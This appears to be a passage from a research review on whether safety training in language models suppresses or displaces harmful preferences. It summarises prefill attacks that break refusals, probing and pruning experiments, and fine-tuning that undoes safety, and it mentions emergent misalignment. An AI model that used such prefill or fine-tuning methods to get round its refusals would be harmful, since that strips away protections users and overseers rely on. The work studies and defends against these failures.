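A model that complies after a prefill might no longer represent the request as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this on four small aligned models. A probe used each model's activations at the last token of the request to score how harmful the request appeared, between 0 and 1. Kwon then prefilled the answer with a short, compliant opening and searched the continuation for refusal phrases.

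| Model | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill | Average probe score when the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, harmless requests scored 0.055 on average. As Kwon makes clear, the prefill could not have changed any of the scores in the table, because the probe reads activations that the model computes before the prefill begins. The table therefore shows that the models complied with requests their activations had registered as harmful, but not that this internal signal withstood an attack.

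Recognition still had some influence on the outcome. With a weaker prefill, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 requests and complied with 29, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse requests with higher probe scores. However, the probe gave unsafe requests from a differently worded test set an average score of only 0.49, so it had partly learned the phrasing of its training examples.

Recognising harm is also different from retaining a preference for harmful words. A content filter can recognise harmful text without any tendency to write it. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it reliably, so we would expect high probe scores after either displacement or suppression.

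Patching tests what the model does with the information. Kwon first replaced the activations at the start of the prefilled answer with average activations from harmful requests, and the model went back to refusing in every case. Patching in activations from harmless requests had the same effect every time, so the first result doesn't show that patching restored a blocked harm signal. Apparently, almost any such replacement interrupted the continuation, and the model then fell back on refusing.

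Kwon got a more believable result with a narrower patch that added only the direction used by the probe. This restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. In a separate test of position, adding the direction throughout the answer restored refusal in 41% of cases, and adding it only over the first half restored refusal in 42%. The figure fell to 6% for the second half alone and 9% for the first token alone. These results agree with the evidence for shallow alignment, although the part of the answer that matters most seems to extend beyond the first token.

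To test how the prefill continues to influence the answer, Kwon also blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the prefilled text. As a control, Kwon removed an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt.

| Share of answers with harmful content | No change | Attention to prefill removed | Other attention removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, aligned | 51% | 18% | 50% |
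| Qwen2.5 1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models, which had no safety training, depended on the prefill in the same way as the aligned model. Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. A harmful continuation is therefore poor evidence that the prefill released a preference that safety training had suppressed.

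The aligned model differed in what replaced the harmful text. Its refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%. Kwon also measured where the probability lost by the compliant continuation went. The proportion that went to refusal words was 0.24 in the aligned model and 0.03 in the base model. Safety training had evidently made refusals a more likely alternative, even after a hostile opening. But most of the probability went to other words, and dividing those into harmful and benign ones would bring the experiment much closer to a test of displacement.

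### The weights behind harmful answers

If safety training only added a mechanism that triggers refusals, the mechanism for writing harmful answers should be organised the same way in a base model and its aligned version. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* compared the two by removing weights. The researchers estimated how much setting each weight to zero would lower the probability of a set of harmful answers. They then zeroed the weights with the largest estimated effects, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. This removed at most about 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

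The researchers scored how the model continued a prefilled answer to each harmful request, from 0 (a refusal or harmless answer) to 1 (full, specific compliance). The table shows the best result for which the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell by no more than five percentage points.

| | Score before pruning | Score after pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.66 | 0.35 | 47.5% |
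| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.58 | 0.05 | 92.2% |

Harmful answers were much easier to remove from the aligned model without damaging its other abilities. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect, which means the result depends on which weights the method selects. The same method failed to remove factual knowledge cleanly, so it can't separate every ability from the rest.

Part of the reduction came from extra refusals. Pruning raised the share of cases in which the aligned model refused or added warnings from 35% to 59%, so some of the removed weights had probably been suppressing refusals. To exclude this effect, the researchers disabled refusal. The unpruned aligned Llama then answered harmful requests readily, with a score of 0.79. Also pruning the model lowered that score by 82.3%, and it often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of a usable answer.

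These results suggest that safety training does more than add a refusal mechanism. If it did only that, disabling the mechanism should leave a model much like the base version, in which harmful and ordinary abilities are hard to separate. In the aligned Llama, they remained separable even without refusals.

The versions of OLMo 3 7B from successive training stages show when this separation developed. The percentages are again reductions in the harmfulness score with accuracy falling by at most five points.

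| OLMo 3 7B version | Refusal intact | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 37.1% | |
| After mid-training | 46.4% | |
| After training on long texts | 70.4% | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more. After DPO, pruning also impaired the harmful answers. Nguyen's coin-flip preference appeared at the DPO stage in a larger OLMo model, so DPO may change more than the opening of an answer. But the training before DPO may also have contributed to these results, and only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of DPO from the effect of its position in the training sequence.

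The contrast between base and aligned models does not hold for every model. Pruning reduced the scores of the Qwen2.5 14B and 32B base models by about 93%, nearly as much as those of their aligned versions. The researchers' explanation is that these base models had already learned to refuse some requests. This is reasonable, but it means that the evidence for a clear contrast comes mostly from Llama and OLMo.

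A deeper change also doesn't necessarily alter the relative probabilities a model gives to words. With refusal disabled, the aligned Llama scored higher than its base version did after the same kind of prefill. The comparison is rough, because the score rewards specific, relevant answers and instruction training makes those more common. Still, it doesn't indicate that alignment weakened the mechanism that produces harmful answers. Alignment made that mechanism more compact, but this doesn't show whether the relative probabilities of words changed.

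The pruned models also suggest that recognising harm is distinct from producing it. When a prefill stopped the pruned Llama from refusing, its explanations of why a request was harmful scored 4.2 out of 5, down only slightly from 4.6. Producing harm was less clearly separate from ordinary abilities. The pruned Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2% before pruning, so some of the removed weights had supported legitimate answers close to the topics it had learned to refuse.

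### Earlier harmful training

All these experiments have to infer what a model preferred before its safety training. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) controlled that earlier training in *DANGERLENS*. They took three sizes of Qwen1.5 and safety-trained one copy of each on 1,000 examples. They trained a second copy of each on 1,000 harmful answers before giving it the same safety training. Afterward, both copies gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the test requests.

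To look for differences inside the models, the researchers took activations from intermediate layers at four places in each safe answer and translated them into lists of the 20 words they most strongly pointed to. A judge model then counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. The list for one refusal, for instance, included "phishing".

They also retrained both copies on harmful answers and measured how quickly unsafe behaviour appeared. In the table, "direct" means safety training alone, and "exposed" means harmful training followed by safety training.

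| Qwen1.5 | Extra hazardous words per list in the exposed model | Harmful answers after a fifth of the retraining (direct / exposed) | Harmful answers after all of it (direct / exposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 18.5% / 25.4% | 26.7% / 29.6% |
| 4B | 0.11 | 32.9% / 44.8% | 40.7% / 41.0% |
| 7B | 0.07 | 43.3% / 47.3% | 45.8% / 51.5% |

The exposed models had more hazardous words in their internal lists and relapsed faster at first, so models with the same safe behaviour can differ in ways that depend on their history. This supports the suppression account's claim that safety training leaves traces of earlier preferences.

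The effects are small, however. An extra 0.11 words per list is about one word in every nine lists. In the 7B model, the difference reversed for cyber abuse and identity-based abuse, and the early gap in harmful answers was smaller than the variation between training runs. When activations were translated with the simpler logit lens, the difference shrank in the two larger models and vanished in the smallest.

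A hazardous word in an intermediate layer is also hard to interpret. The judge was given only the request and the word, so it could not tell whether the model had activated "phishing" to write a phishing email or to recognise one. Yang and colleagues sort words by their role in the request, but a word for a harmful method is useful for both purposes. The exposed models had also received more training overall. A third copy, trained first on 1,000 harmless answers, would show how much of the difference came from the harmful content.

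The directly aligned models had never gone through the harmful training stage, yet by the end of the retraining they gave harmful answers almost as often as the exposed models. That stage therefore can't explain most of the relapse, which came either from tendencies the original Qwen models already had or from new learning.

### Rebound in fine-tuning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, present a theory that helps to explain why safety can disappear so quickly. It starts from the fact that every step of supervised fine-tuning makes the words in the training answer more likely and the words the model would otherwise have chosen less likely. If a model strongly favours refusals, the second effect weakens them, whatever the training answer contains.

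They call the first effect the driving force and the second the rebound force. Let a be the probability that the model's answer will be aligned. In the simplest version of the theory, where training on one word does not directly affect the logits of others, the rebound force is

rebound = −a × N(aligned) + (1 − a) × N(non-aligned)

N measures how narrow a set of answers is. It is the sum of the squared next-word probabilities within that set, so it equals 1 if only one word is possible and 0.25 if four words are equally likely.

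Suppose a is 0.9 and non-aligned answers can begin with any of ten equally likely words, so N(non-aligned) is 0.1. If every refusal begins with the same word, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If refusals can begin with any of four equally likely words, the rebound is −0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.215, about a quarter as strong. A model that always refuses the same way should therefore lose its safety training more easily. Fine-tuning on texts unrelated to safety can also weaken that training, because such texts do little to counter the rebound.

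Huang and colleagues took base models that had learned only to follow instructions, trained them to answer safely, and then trained them on unsafe answers. Safety fell quickly to its original level, however long the safety training had lasted. Models that had learned to refuse with a fixed template lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, whether the later training used unsafe answers or ordinary instructions.

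Rapid reversal seems to be a general feature of recent fine-tuning and is not specific to safety. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, training models to misbehave and then giving them benign examples, and the misbehaviour mostly disappeared within a few steps. The rapid loss of safety training is therefore weak evidence that the unsafe preferences were the real ones and safety was a thin layer on top, since the same reasoning would imply that good behaviour was the real preference of the models trained to misbehave.

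Traces of earlier training can also remain after the behaviour it produced has faded. In a third stage, Huang and colleagues took models whose scores had fallen back to about the original level and trained them again on the first-stage data. Models that had trained longer in the first stage relearned faster. This happened with safety training, training to misbehave, and training to write positive or negative film reviews. So a model that has apparently lost its safety training may still retain part of it, just as the exposed models in the DangerLens study retained part of their harmful training.

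The researchers describe these results as consistent with their theory, but they can't calculate the two forces directly for models of this size. The theory also covers only supervised fine-tuning on limited data. Its prediction about varied refusals is the most useful part because developers can apply it when they write training examples.

### Safety from pretraining

If fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pretrained state, the preferences they acquired in pretraining matter a great deal. Alignment pretraining, which Maini and colleagues used to produce their safer base model, shapes those preferences from the start.

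Such a model's base preferences are already fairly safe, so an adversarial frame that fully restored them might do much less damage than usual, even if the suppression account correctly describes later safety training. However, a safer starting point doesn't guarantee that the model resists harmful retraining. To test this, researchers would need to give a conventional and a safety-pretrained model the same safety training, retrain both on the same harmful data, and compare how fast each loses its safe behavior.

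The OLMo results suggest that ordinary developers may already be doing a little of this without treating it as safety training. The largest early improvement in separating harmful from ordinary abilities, from 46.4% to 70.4%, came with training on long texts, before supervised fine-tuning. Pruned models from that stage also showed the first increase in refusals. In a paired comparison that uses the last pretrained version as the base model, such changes would count as part of the original preferences.

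### When a behaviour returns

When an aligned model gives harmful answers again after further training, those answers alone don't show whether the old preference survived or the model learned the behaviour again from the new data, especially if that data contained harmful answers.

In the pruning experiments, the researchers set the critical weights to zero, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still largely restored harmful answers. Training must have rebuilt something, because part of the original mechanism was gone. The return of a behavior can therefore mislead if it is taken as proof that the original mechanism survived intact. The recovery was incomplete, and some answers had the form of harmful instructions but no usable content. This suggests that the model relied on knowledge it still had but did not fully regain the ability to express it.

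Training sometimes creates tendencies the base model never had, as in some of the fine-tuned Llama models in Nguyen's coin-flip test. The pruning study examined emergent misalignment, a related effect in which training on bad advice in a narrow area makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Removing the weights behind harmful answers before such training did not prevent the wider misbehaviour, but removing a different small set of weights reduced it. Broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning is therefore probably not just the return of whatever a model uses to answer harmful requests.

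How quickly further training restores a behaviour is more informative than whether it does, provided there is a control that never learned the behaviour. If an aligned model relapses after 50 steps and the control needs 500 to learn the behaviour, the aligned model probably retained something useful. If both need 50 steps, the relapse is not evidence of retention. EleutherAI's filtered models come close to such a control, and they withstood far more training on dangerous biology than it usually takes to undo refusals. The comparison is imperfect because refusing and lacking knowledge are different obstacles, but it suggests that quick relapses in ordinary models draw on what they learned in pretraining.

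Training on harmless data is better still, because it can't directly teach harmful answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, researchers fine-tuned aligned models on ordinary instructions, which made all of them more likely to answer harmful requests. The researchers repeated the process with pruned versions of the models.

| Harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning | Not pruned | Pruned first |
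|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.300 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.204 | 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.224 | 0.153 |

In Llama, the harmful answers that came back depended almost entirely on weights already present before the fine-tuning, which is fairly strong evidence that an existing mechanism had survived alignment. The effect was much weaker in the largest Qwen model, where pruning removed only about a third of the score. Perhaps the pruned set missed some of the relevant weights, or the fine-tuning created another way to produce the same answers.

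Even the Llama result is about whole answers, so it does not show whether the model's relative preferences among other words also returned to the base model's. Measuring b/r before and after harmless fine-tuning would test this. If harmful mass rose while the benign words kept the advantage they had gained in alignment, the model would have recovered a harmful ability without losing the displacement. If b/r also fell back to the base model's value, the evidence that the old preferences had remained intact would be considerably stronger.
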